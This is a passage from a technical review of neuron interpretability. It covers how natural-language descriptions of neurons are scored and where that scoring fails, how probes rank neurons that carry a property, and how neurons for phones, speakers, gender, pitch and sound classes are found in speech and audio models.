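A fair sample of inputs for a rarely active neuron has to be large, which makes human ratings expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) proposes using a model to select the most informative inputs for people to rate, including some outside the neuron's top activations.

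### Errors behind high scores

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked the best descriptions from Bills and colleagues for both kinds of error. They sampled 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and wrote sentences containing them. The researchers also searched a corpus for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each token fitted the description.

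Precision was 0.64, recall was 0.50 and the average F1 was 0.56. A neuron described as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300 neurons, a higher simulation score didn't predict a higher F1 (correlation −0.1). The test was strict in that it counted every positive activation, however weak, as firing.

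Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong description can get a high simulation score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If 1 percent of passages contain "2001", five random passages have about a 5 percent chance of including one. If none of the five contains "2001", the score can be perfect even though half of the description is wrong.

They also tested whether the described neurons had the expected effect on the model's output. For example, they ran the model on "The year after 2000 is" and copied a group of neurons' activations into a run on "The year after 2023 is". If those neurons represent the year, the model should now answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had no more effect than random ones. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect. In the first layer,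 the top 20 percent of neurons chosen this way accounted for 80 percent of the effect.

Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough, so descriptions of what activates a neuron were a poor guide to which neurons to edit. A neuron may still be relevant even if changing it alone isn't enough, because other neurons may carry the same information.

Some descriptions were too vague to be clearly right or wrong. One was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. More than 30 percent of the GPT-2 XL descriptions contained the phrase "related to".

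### Getting a high score without the description

Language models can also score descriptions by answering yes-or-no questions, which costs much less than predicting every activation. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that this approach could describe and score 1.5 million learned features of GPT-2 for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. In one version, called fuzzing, a model reads the description and a passage with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. The answer should be yes in about half the cases, where the marked tokens activated the feature, and no in the rest, where the marks are on random tokens in a passage that didn't activate it. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring neurons and learned features, publishes such scores.

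Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that the way a program assembles these questions can reveal the answers. In 1,001 fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia, covering 500 features of GPT-2 small, passages averaged 3.6 marks if they didn't activate the feature and 1.9 if they did. A rule that only counted marks reached 96.9 percent accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of passage, while language models that had read the descriptions reached 83.8 percent. The rule requires knowing how many marks the non-activating passages have, but a version without that information still reached 90.2 percent on 500 new features, compared with 84.4 percent for the language models.

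The simulation scores for neurons have a similar weakness, because a description can apparently get much of its score by separating top-activating passages from random ones, without identifying the tokens that matter. Chen examined 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's release, whose files list each neuron's five top-activating passages before the random ones. A rule that predicted the same high activation for every token in the first five passages, and none in the rest, had an average correlation of 0.227. GPT-4's simulator scored 0.160 using the real descriptions. GPT-4 never saw the order of the passages, so it couldn't have exploited it.

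The descriptions still carry information. Another scoring model scored 0.197 when Chen gave it the real descriptions of the 400 neurons, and 0.017 when each neuron had another neuron's description. Making the number and position of marks uninformative also barely changed the accuracy of one fuzzing model, Llama 3.1 70B, so that model wasn't relying on the marks.

Chen did not find that these flaws change which features rank highest, but the test covered only 49 features. It also failed to detect a flaw that Chen had deliberately added to half the features, so it may have missed real effects. The published rankings may therefore be sound, but a high score is weak evidence for a description unless it exceeds the score of a rule that ignores the description.

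### Checking a published description

A researcher who wants to rely on a description can check it in a few minutes with access to the model:

1. Confirm which pole it describes, and which model and corpus the examples came from.
2. Replace vague wording with something testable. "Words related to pizza" could become "names of pizza toppings, but not of other Italian food".
3. Write about ten sentences that fit the description, avoiding the words in its published examples. If the neuron stays silent on many of them, the description is too broad.
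4. Write some near misses, such as "stop" without "don't" before it, and check that the neuron stays silent.
5. Collect random passages in which the neuron fires at weak and medium strength. If many don't fit, the description is too narrow or covers only one of several meanings.
6. Find out how the publisher calculated the score. Correlation or F1 on a large random sample means more than agreement with top examples, and scores from different simulators or different sets of passages aren't comparable.
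7. Score a description of some other neuron on the same passages, along with a simple rule that ignores descriptions. The real description should clearly beat both.
8. Before using the description to predict the neuron's effect on the model's answers, change its activation and see what happens.

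## Using probes to find neurons that carry a known property

The methods so far start with a neuron and identify what it responds to. Researchers can also start with a property, such as whether a word is a verb, a passage is in French or a speaker is a woman, and look for the neurons that carry it. They need examples labelled for the property and a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, and the probe's weights suggest which neurons carry it.

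### Training a probe and ranking neurons

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, set out a procedure that many later studies follow. They ran a model on labelled sentences and recorded the list of activations, z, for each word. The probe has one weight per neuron for each label, and θ_l stands for the weights of label l. The probe gives that label the probability:

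P(l) = exp(θ_l · z) / sum of exp(θ_m · z) over all labels m

If there are only two labels, with dot products of 2 and 0, the first gets a probability of 88 percent. Training chooses the weights that minimize:

loss = −sum of log P(correct label) + λ₁ × sum of |weights| + λ₂ × sum of weights²

The first term penalizes wrong predictions. The other two keep the weights small, and their combination is called an elastic net. The absolute-value penalty (alone, the lasso) sets many weights to exactly zero, which picks out a few neurons. The squared penalty (alone, ridge) spreads weight across neurons that carry the same signal. Suppose two neurons always have equal activations and the probe needs a total weight of 2 on them. The absolute-value penalty is 2λ₁ however the probe splits that weight. The squared penalty is 4λ₂ if one neuron gets all of it, but only 2λ₂ if each neuron gets half.

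Researchers then rank the neurons by the absolute value of their weights. If the weights for a label are 5, −3, 1, 0.5 and −0.5, their absolute values add up to 10, so the first neuron accounts for 50 percent of the total and the first two account for 80 percent. The ranking only makes sense if the neurons' activations have similar ranges, because a neuron with activations ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect.

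Dalvi and colleagues studied two recurrent networks, one for translation and one for predicting the next word. They used "neuron" to mean a coordinate of the hidden state, not an MLP neuron. A probe trained to predict English parts of speech from all of the translation model's neurons was 93.5 percent accurate. Retraining the probe on only the top 10 percent of neurons gave 89.1 percent accuracy, and retraining it on the bottom 10 percent gave 80.6 percent, so the information was spread widely. However, giving each word its most common tag would have been 91.6 percent accurate, so much of the probe's accuracy could come from recognizing words rather than grammar.

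Some properties needed far fewer units than others. Dalvi and colleagues counted the units that held the top 25 percent of the weight for each label. The names of months took only a couple, while nouns, verbs and adjectives each took several dozen. One unit distinguished tense, with high positive values on present-tense verbs such as "supports" and strongly negative values on past-tense verbs. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports a similar contrast in transformers, where a few neurons carried interjections and many carried verbs.

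### The sentiment neuron

The best-known neuron found with a probe comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). Radford and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte, usually one character, in 82 million Amazon reviews, without labels for which reviews were positive. When they trained lasso probes on the network's units, they noticed that a single unit tracked sentiment. On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on this unit classified sentiment correctly 92.30 percent of the time, compared with 92.88 percent for a probe on all 4,096 units.

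Radford and colleagues inferred that the unit holds almost everything the network retains about sentiment. The comparison shows that the other units add little, but they could still repeat the same information. Better evidence that the unit matters to the network is that fixing its value at 1 during writing produced positive reviews, while fixing it at −1 produced negative ones, sometimes with a positive sentence. Sentiment is a favourable case, because it affects the wording of a whole review and the network had trained only on reviews.

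### Limiting the probe to k neurons

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used k-sparse probes to measure how concentrated a property is. These probes can give a non-zero weight to at most k neurons, so with k = 1 the probe is a threshold on one neuron.

The difficulty is choosing the neurons. A layer of Pythia-1B has 8,192 of them, which allows about 4 × 10^32 different groups of ten. The quickest solution is to score each neuron separately:

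score = mean activation with the property − mean activation without it

The researcher keeps the k neurons with the largest absolute scores and trains a logistic probe on them. In tests by Gurnee and colleagues, this method reached an average F1 of 0.832 with one neuron and 0.890 with eight. A method designed to find the best possible group scored 0.831 and 0.902, and took about 180 times as long. Randomly chosen neurons scored 0.573 and 0.755.

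The way accuracy rises with k suggests how a layer represents a property. In this made-up example, half of the inputs have the property, so guessing gives 50 percent:

| Property | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 97% | 97% | One neuron tracks the property closely |
| B | 60% | 97% | 98% | A small group of neurons carries it |
| C | 55% | 68% | 90% | Many neurons each carry a little of it, or the probe combines weak clues |
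| D | 51% | 52% | 54% | A linear probe can't read it from this layer |

Curve B can arise in several ways. Suppose the property is "athlete" and the layer has five neurons, one for each of five equally common sports. A single neuron fires for a fifth of the athletes and for no one else, so its accuracy is (20 + 100) / 2, or 60 percent, while all five neurons together reach 100 percent. A group of polysemantic neurons that only identify athletes jointly, as superposition predicts, could give the same curve. Gurnee and colleagues suggest checking which neurons fire together, since only one of the sport neurons should fire for each athlete. This check doesn't settle every case, because a probe for living female footballers might combine separate neurons for "alive", "female" and "football", which would also fire together.

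For curve C, the researcher should compare the result with that for random neurons. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) trained probes for parts of speech on BERT. With 100 neurons, the probes were 92 percent accurate when the neurons were random and 95 to 98 percent accurate when ranking methods had chosen them. With 30 neurons, accuracy was 81 percent for random neurons and 91 to 95 percent for chosen ones.

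### Single-purpose and overlapping neurons

Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the early layers, they looked for neurons that detect two-word phrases such as "social security". They found many that distinguished a phrase almost perfectly from other pairs containing only one of its words. On a much larger corpus, however, these neurons also fired on a wide range of unrelated phrases.

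Several neurons that each fire on many things can together identify one phrase. In Pythia-1B, three neurons in the same layer all fired on "social security", but each also fired on other things. Adding up their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. This works well for phrases because two different two-word phrases can't end at the same token, so they are never present at once to interfere with each other. The neurons in the early layers also had large input weights and strongly negative biases. Simple models of superposition predict this pattern, though it could have other causes.

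Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the middle layers that seemed to have a single purpose, such as detecting French, patent documents or code in the Go programming language. The Go neuron fired on the keyword "return" in Go but not in other languages. Setting one French neuron to zero raised the prediction error on French text by 8 percent in the smallest model, but by only 0.2 percent in the largest. The error on other kinds of text barely changed.

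A neuron can have a high probe score for one property and still respond to others. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, yet those titles accounted for less than half of its activations in ordinary text. Most of the other activations were on section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negative examples to lower the score. Including more text that resembles titles among the negative examples would have revealed this.

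Larger models needed fewer neurons per property on average, but not for every kind of property. Programming languages and facts about people became concentrated in fewer neurons, while parts of speech and two-word phrases changed little. Some properties may need more neurons in a larger model. For example, a small model might have one neuron for text in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

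Other properties were not carried by any small group of neurons. When Gurnee and colleagues looked for a neuron that detects false statements, the probe's accuracy kept rising until it used about 1,000 neurons, where it reached 90 percent. They suspect that even this probe detected surprising sentence endings rather than falsehood.

### Neurons inside experts

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) used k-sparse probes to compare mixtures of experts, whose MLP layers are split into experts, with dense models, which have no experts. They tested 12 models on 58 concepts, covering parts of speech, LaTeX, code and ordinary text. They matched models by the number of parameters active for each token, for example Qwen3-30B-A3B with the dense Qwen3-4B. For each concept and each k, they used the best layer, or the best expert in the best layer.

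Probes on experts had higher F1 scores for nearly every concept, and the gap was largest at k = 1, where experts often came close to their best possible score. Models that use a smaller share of their experts per token did better. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6 percent, scored higher than Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter. OLMoE-1B-7B also scored higher than the dense OLMo-7B, which has seven times as many active parameters, so total size doesn't explain the difference.

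Herbst and colleagues conclude that expert neurons are less polysemantic, but their comparison may have favoured the experts. A model with many experts has more neurons to choose from, so its best one is more likely to score well by luck. The researchers also probed each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. If nine out of ten of those tokens had the property, a probe that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 0.95, unless the researchers rebalanced the examples after routing. And as the paper-title neuron showed, a one-neuron probe can score well on a neuron that also responds to other things. Still, the result suggests that a practitioner with a mixture-of-experts model should try single neurons first.

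### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe learns from labelled examples, so its accuracy may come from what it has learned rather than from what the model represents. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that can learn to label the vector for "walk" as a verb without using any information about the word's role in the sentence.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Walk" might always be a preposition, for instance. Since these labels follow no grammatical rule, a probe can only learn them by memorizing words. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

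selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe was no better than the linear one on real labels but much better at memorizing. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate than one on the first, at 96.6 percent, but more selective, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have a small lead in accuracy because it makes words easier to identify.

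Selectivity measures the model's activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74 percent on random labels, which made it look like the least selective of those tested, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a model's activations can't help with a random task. A probe has to identify a word before it can output that word's label, and the activations can at least help with that.

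Researchers still use control tasks, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reading a probe's accuracy alongside its selectivity. The random labels should preserve any shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would work when copied into another run. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. The study therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and retrained the probes. All 50 probes did better on the real labels, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

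Gurnee and colleagues argue that very sparse probes largely avoid the problem, because a probe with one weight and a threshold can't memorize a vocabulary. But when a researcher searches many neurons for the best match, some may fit the labels by chance. If 8,192 neurons each fired at random on half of all inputs, about 11 of them would match at least 17 out of 20 labels. A researcher therefore needs many examples, and needs to test the chosen neuron on data that wasn't used to choose it.

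### Comparing neuron rankings

Correlated neurons make a ranking hard to interpret. If ten neurons carry the same signal, ridge splits the weight between them, and all ten may rank below a less informative neuron that has no duplicates. The lasso may keep one and discard the other nine. Elastic net is a compromise between the two. Gurnee and colleagues recommend removing the neurons already found and repeating the search, so that the duplicates turn up in later rounds.

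Ranking neurons without a probe avoids splitting weight between them. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) introduced Probeless, which ranks neurons by how much their mean activation differs between labels. For a property with two labels, such as singular and plural, this is the difference in means that Gurnee and colleagues later used to select neurons. In a middle layer of multilingual BERT, 70 of the top 100 units for singular and plural were the same in Spanish and French, compared with 13 expected by chance.

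The method can miss a neuron that marks a property with both positive and negative values. The unit with positive values on present-tense verbs and negative values on past-tense verbs could average near zero over all verbs, and would then rank low for "verb" but high for tense. A linear probe limited to that unit would also have trouble identifying verbs, because a single threshold can't select both extremes.

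Antverg and Belinkov also showed that a probe's accuracy is a poor test of a neuron ranking. They combined two probes with several rankings across nine languages. A probe that assumes bell-shaped (Gaussian) activations was sometimes more accurate with a random or even reversed ranking than a linear probe was with its best ranking. The Gaussian probe was also less selective, so part of its advantage came from memorizing words.

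Since nobody knows the correct ranking, Fan and colleagues measured how far six methods agree. They compared each method's top 10, 30 and 50 units with a consensus of the other methods, using IoU to measure the overlap. The scores below are averages for parts of speech in three layers of BERT:

| Method | How it ranks neurons | Agreement with the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | Difference in mean activation | 0.532 |
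| Elastic net | Weights of a probe with both penalties | 0.514 |
| Lasso | Weights of a probe with the absolute-value penalty | 0.473 |
| IoU | Overlap between high activations and the property | 0.365 |
| Ridge | Weights of a probe with the squared penalty | 0.362 |
| Gaussian | Adds the most informative neuron at each step | 0.169 |
| Random | Random order | 0.021 |

Probeless also had the highest agreement in most layers of the two other models. High agreement doesn't show that a method is correct, since methods can agree because they are similar. For example, elastic net includes the lasso penalty, and the top units from elastic net and lasso overlapped by up to 64 percent. Probeless trains no classifier, yet its top units overlapped with those from elastic net by up to 66 percent, which is better evidence that both find informative units. These units were coordinates of each layer's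 output, so the results may not apply to MLP neurons.

A property that a probe can read may still play no part in the model's predictions, so the neurons a probe ranks highly are candidates to test by intervention. When Antverg and Belinkov changed the activations of highly ranked units, those chosen by Probeless affected the model's output more than those chosen by the two probe-based rankings, although Probeless hadn't done best in the probing tests. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that tracked people's gender, their occupation or whether they were alive, but ablating single neurons had very little effect on the model's answers. Either other neurons carried the same facts, or these neurons responded to facts that earlier layers had computed.

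### Probing neurons in speech models

*What do End-to-End Speech Models Learn about Speaker, Language and Channel Information?* (Chowdhury, Durrani and Ali, 2023) applied the elastic-net procedure to four speech models. Two were convolutional networks, one trained to identify Arabic dialects and the other to recognize speakers. The other two were transformers, with 3 and 12 layers, trained to fill in hidden parts of a recording. The researchers averaged each unit's activations over each utterance's frames and gave the probe the averages from all layers at once.

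They then looked for the smallest share of top-ranked units that could match the accuracy of all units to within about one percentage point. Each cell gives the accuracy with all units, followed by that share:

| Property | Always choosing the commonest label | Dialect network | Speaker network | Small transformer | Large transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's gender | 56.7% | 98.2%; 5% | 96.8%; 50% | 99.2%; 15% | 98.1%; 10% |
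| Language (7) | 15.0% | 86.0%; 20% | 76.0%; 10% | 57.4%; 75% | 76.2%; 50% |
| Arabic dialect (5) | 23.1% | 55.6%; 25% | 39.1%; 5% | 36.7%; 50% | 39.2%; 15% |
| Recording channel (3) | 32.1% | 93.9%; 10% | 85.5%; 1% | 86.8%; 20% | 96.6%; 10% |

The probe needed as little as 1 percent of the speaker network's units, or 111 of 11,100, to identify the recording channel, such as telephone or satellite broadcast. It needed only 5 percent for dialect, but that small share means less because the probe was wrong about dialect most of the time even with all the units.

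Even when a small share of units is enough to predict a property, other units may carry it too. In the dialect network, a probe on the top 5 percent of units identified gender with 98.7 percent accuracy, and a probe on a random 5 percent reached 94.7 percent. The gender information was redundant, so removing the top units might not remove it from the network. Dialect information was less redundant, with 55.4 percent accuracy for the top quarter of units and 50.3 percent for a random quarter.

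Only the speaker network clearly represented who was speaking, and only in its final layers. For English, Chowdhury and colleagues needed 75 percent of the last layer's units to match its full performance, and a random 75 percent did just as well. About 40 percent of the units they selected for voice identity were also selected for gender. This overlap makes sense in a network trained to tell voices apart, but it means editing the "gender units" could also damage speaker recognition.

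Selectivity was high for gender, language and channel, but control tasks are a weaker test for speech than for text. A probe can benefit from memorizing words because they recur in the test data, but a particular utterance seldom recurs. The gender test used only speakers who were absent from training, which was a more useful precaution because the probe couldn't succeed by recognizing individual voices.

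The probes also helped trace a bias to the training data. Fewer than a third of the speakers in the dialect network's training set were women, and the network's upper layers carried a lot of information about gender. Chowdhury and colleagues trained two new versions on four dialects, one with the natural mix of men and women and one with equal numbers. The probes detected less information about gender in the upper layers of the balanced version.

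Averaging a neuron's activity over an utterance works for properties that last throughout a recording, such as the speaker's voice or the channel, but it hides neurons that fire for only a few frames on a single vowel or consonant. To find these neurons, researchers keep the individual frames and count how often a neuron's activity coincides with each labelled sound.

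## Finding neurons for phones, speakers and sounds in speech models

A phone is a single speech sound, such as the vowel in "cat" or the "t" at its end. In *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced a counting procedure for finding neurons that respond to phones, a speaker's gender or pitch. They studied self-supervised models, which learn without transcripts by filling in hidden parts of recordings. Their main example was MelHuBERT, a version of HuBERT that takes a spectrogram as input and has 3,072 MLP neurons per layer.

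### Counting when a neuron is active

The procedure treats each layer separately and needs recordings with a phone label for every frame:

1. In each frame, rank the layer's neurons by the absolute value of their activation. Mark the top 1 percent, about 30 neurons, as active.
2. For each neuron and each phone, estimate the probability that the neuron is active given the phone. This is the number of the phone's frames in which the neuron is active, divided by all of the phone's frames.
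3. Compare this probability with a baseline of 1 percent. Every frame has the same number of active neurons, so 1 percent is the average over all neurons for any phone.
4. Sort the phones into groups, for example 15 vowels, 15 voiced consonants such as "b" and 9 unvoiced consonants such as "p". A neuron belongs to a group if it exceeds the baseline for at least 80 percent of the group's phones.
5. Remove every neuron that belongs to more than one group. The neurons left in each group are its group neurons, and all the group neurons together are the property neurons.

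The first step uses a ranking because these models use GELU, which, unlike ReLU, has no natural cutoff between active and inactive.

This made-up example has two groups of five phones, and each phone has 1,000 frames. The baseline is therefore 10 frames, and a neuron belongs to a group only if it exceeds that baseline for four phones.

| Neuron | Active frames for each vowel | Active frames for each unvoiced consonant | Result |
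|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120, 90, 60, 45, 8 | 3, 0, 5, 2, 1 | Vowel neuron |
| B | 300, 0, 2, 4, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | In neither group |
| C | 80, 75, 90, 60, 70 | 40, 55, 35, 60, 20 | In both groups, so removed |
| D | 12, 14, 11, 13, 6 | 9, 8, 9, 7, 9 | Vowel neuron |

Neuron B is the most selective of the four, but it doesn't qualify because it responds to only one vowel. If each phone were its own group, which Lin and colleagues also tried, B would qualify and A would not. Neuron D qualifies as a vowel neuron although it is active only slightly more often for vowels than for consonants. Each count only has to be above the baseline, by any amount, so a property neuron can be inactive in more than 98 percent of a phone's frames.

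To find neurons for gender, Lin and colleagues estimated the probabilities separately for all phones spoken by women and all phones spoken by men. For pitch, they used three ranges, with boundaries at about 129 and 180 hertz, and left out unvoiced consonants, which have no pitch.

### Neurons for phones, gender and pitch

Lin and colleagues first compared phones by the neurons they activate. In every layer of MelHuBERT, phones from the same group tended to activate similar neurons, most clearly in layer 8. Sounds such as "w" and "y" fell between the vowels and the consonants, although Lin and colleagues had labelled them consonants. This suggests that the patterns reflect real similarities between sounds, not just the chosen groups.

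Gender and pitch showed clear patterns only in the first two layers and the last, and the middle layers had few neurons for either. HuBERT and WavLM, a similar model from Microsoft, also had distinct patterns for all three properties, but wav2vec 2.0 scored poorly on gender and pitch. Many neurons in MelHuBERT's first layer were counted as both gender and pitch neurons. Men's voices are lower on average, so some of the "gender neurons" may respond only to pitch.

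To test whether these neurons matter, Lin and colleagues used a version of MelHuBERT that they had trained further to identify speakers. They erased the output vectors of one gender's group neurons by setting them to zero, then measured the rise in identification errors in percentage points:

| Neurons erased | Rise in errors for men | Rise in errors for women |
|---|---|---|
| Male group | 22.4 | 2.2 |
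| Female group | 4.1 | 18.6 |

Each group of neurons mattered much more for its own gender, which general damage to the model wouldn't explain. But the test erased whole groups, so it doesn't show what any single neuron contributes.

Lin and colleagues also pruned the original MelHuBERT, permanently removing neurons to make it smaller. The standard method removes the neurons with the smallest weights. When they removed about 80 percent of the neurons but protected the property neurons, the model kept more of its ability to recognize phones, identify speakers and reconstruct pitch than it did with the standard method. Pruning gives weaker evidence about the neurons' original roles than erasing them does, because the researchers retrained the model afterward, so the remaining neurons could have taken on new roles.

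### Looking for speaker neurons without speaker labels

*Identifying Speaker Information in Feed-Forward Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (Lin, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) looks for speaker neurons by replacing the speaker labels with a few clusters, which a program can find without any labelling. If each speaker were a separate group, almost no neurons would remain with hundreds of speakers, because the last step removes any neuron shared by two groups.

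They sorted frames into three sound clusters using the output of MelHuBERT's ninth layer. One cluster contained mostly vowels, another vowels and voiced consonants, and the third mostly consonants. They also sorted whole recordings into two voice clusters using i-vectors, which are numerical summaries of how a recording sounds. They assigned a neuron to a voice cluster if it exceeded the baseline in all three sound clusters, and again removed neurons assigned to both voice clusters.

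The two voice clusters largely matched gender, with one 97 percent male and the other 90 percent female. The resulting neurons may therefore help identify speakers by separating men from women, without representing any particular person.

Lin, Cheng and colleagues then removed about 70 percent of the MLP neurons in one step and measured how often a simple classifier could identify the speaker from the model's output:

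| Neurons protected | MelHuBERT | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 64.0% | 75.2% |
| Those with the largest weights | 54.1% | 63.4% |
| Property neurons from the 2024 procedure | 58.3% | 66.1% |
| Neurons from both kinds of cluster | 63.0% | 70.7% |

Protecting the cluster neurons helped much less when pruning was gradual, down to 512 neurons per layer, and training continued. It improved accuracy by only 1.6 points in MelHuBERT and 0.9 points in wav2vec 2.0.

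With 39 sound clusters instead of three, few neurons in the middle layers qualified, and gradual pruning left MelHuBERT with 50.0 percent accuracy, below the 51.0 percent from ordinary pruning. Leaving the sound-cluster neurons unprotected hurt speaker identification slightly more than leaving the voice-cluster neurons unprotected. The protected neurons as a group help identify speakers, but calling them all speaker neurons would be misleading.

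### Class-specific neurons in a general audio model

Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, extended this kind of search to music and everyday sounds. They studied M2D, a self-supervised transformer with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in total. They considered a neuron active for a clip if its activation was positive, and estimated the probability of this for each class, such as "cough" or "jazz". They then measured how concentrated the neuron's activity was:

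share of a class = probability for that class / sum of the probabilities for all classes

activation entropy = −sum of share × log(share) over all classes

Suppose a neuron is active in 60 percent of clips from one class and 10 percent of clips from each of two others. Dividing each rate by their sum gives shares of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, which have an entropy of 0.74. If the three shares were equal, the entropy would be 1.10, the maximum for three classes.

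Kawamura and colleagues discarded the 5 percent of neurons that were least active, then kept the 1 or 2 percent with the lowest entropy. From these, they selected the neurons with a probability for some class in the top 5 percent. They did this for eight datasets and compared M2D with a network of the same design that had learned from labelled sounds:

| | Self-supervised | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|
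| Average number of neurons per class | 101.7 | 55.2 |
| Classes with at least one neuron | Almost 100% | 87% |

The gap was largest for a set of speech recordings grouped by the speaker's gender and nationality, where the network trained on labels had neurons for only 49 percent of the classes. The second filter keeps a fixed share of neurons, so it would select some even if none were specialized. Comparing the two networks is therefore more informative than looking at either count alone.

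Kawamura and colleagues found many of the same neurons when they repeated the search on a different dataset. In M2D, the neurons for women's voices in one dataset overlapped mainly with those for women's voices in another, and the same was true for men's voices. In both networks, neurons for very high and very low notes also recurred across two datasets of synthesizer sounds.

Other overlaps suggest that the neurons respond to how something sounds rather than its category. The neurons for "cough" overlapped more with those for "dog" than with those for coughing in the other dataset. "Train" overlapped with "wind", perhaps because recordings of trains often contain wind noise. Anger shared many neurons with happiness, and both typically involve energetic speech.

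When Kawamura and colleagues switched off the 22 neurons shared by anger and happiness, a classifier using the model's output became worse at recognizing both emotions, while its recognition of other emotions changed little. Switching off 22 random neurons had smaller, scattered effects. The results for music were less clear, as switching off 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz improved recognition of country and pop, perhaps because the classifier had relied on those neurons too much. Switching off 26 random neurons had no effect.

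### Low entropy may not pick the neurons that matter

Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, compared entropy with other ways of choosing neurons. They studied three language models that accept speech and asked each model to name the speaker's emotion. For each emotion, they chose 0.5 percent of the neurons and switched them off. Each cell gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the chosen emotion and then for the other emotions:

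| How they chose the neurons | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most often active | −7.6; −7.3 | +0.3; −0.6 | −34.6; −35.3 |
| Lowest entropy | +1.0; 0.0 | −0.8; −0.9 | −6.5; −1.9 |
| Largest difference from the average emotion | −13.1; +0.2 | −13.6; −1.3 | −15.2; −2.0 |
| Largest lead over the second emotion | −13.5; +1.8 | −11.7; +0.4 | −14.6; +0.7 |

The last two methods found neurons that mattered mainly for one emotion, while entropy usually didn't, possibly because it ignores how often a neuron is active overall. Suppose neuron X is active for 2 percent of angry speech and 0.1 percent of each of two other emotions, while neuron Y is active for 90 percent of angry speech and 50 percent of each of the others. X has the lower entropy, 0.37 against 1.06, but its activation rate is only 1.9 percentage points higher for anger than for the other emotions,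 while Y's is 40 points higher.

Kawamura and colleagues partly avoid this problem by discarding the least active neurons and checking the probability for each class. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so the failure of entropy here doesn't invalidate their results, but it is a reason to try a second method and check the neurons it finds by switching them off.

### Averaged profiles and maps

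Before this work on transformers, Krug and Stober adapted a method from neuroscience. Neuroscientists often play the same sound many times, line up the brain recordings at the moment of the sound and average them, so that unrelated activity cancels out. Krug and Stober averaged the activity of an 11-layer convolutional speech recognizer over many speakers' versions of each phone. They used these averages to choose the groups of five neurons for which they constructed spectrograms.

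They centred each example on the moment when the layer's activations mattered most for the network's prediction, which they estimated by multiplying each activation by its gradient. They then averaged the activations for each phone, subtracted the average over all speech and scaled down values with little influence on the prediction. The resulting profiles were similar for similar phones, such as related consonants, from layer 10 onwards. Subtracting the overall average removes much of the activity that all speech has in common, but averaging over each phone can hide a neuron that responds to only some versions of it.

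The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so a plot of their activations looks like noise. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition with Learned Topographic Filter Maps*, Krug and Stober (2019) trained a recognizer with an extra condition that placed similar filters next to each other on a grid. They hoped each phone would activate its own region, as some functions do in the brain. But a phone such as "t" activated many regions, and inputs constructed for the most active region didn't resemble the phone.

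Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps*, later removed the need for special training. They took a trained network and arranged its neurons on a map, placing those with similar average activations close together. They developed the method on images of handwritten digits. The map helps people spot groups of neurons that are active together, but a neuron's position on it does not affect the network's computation.

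### One frame holds information about several phones

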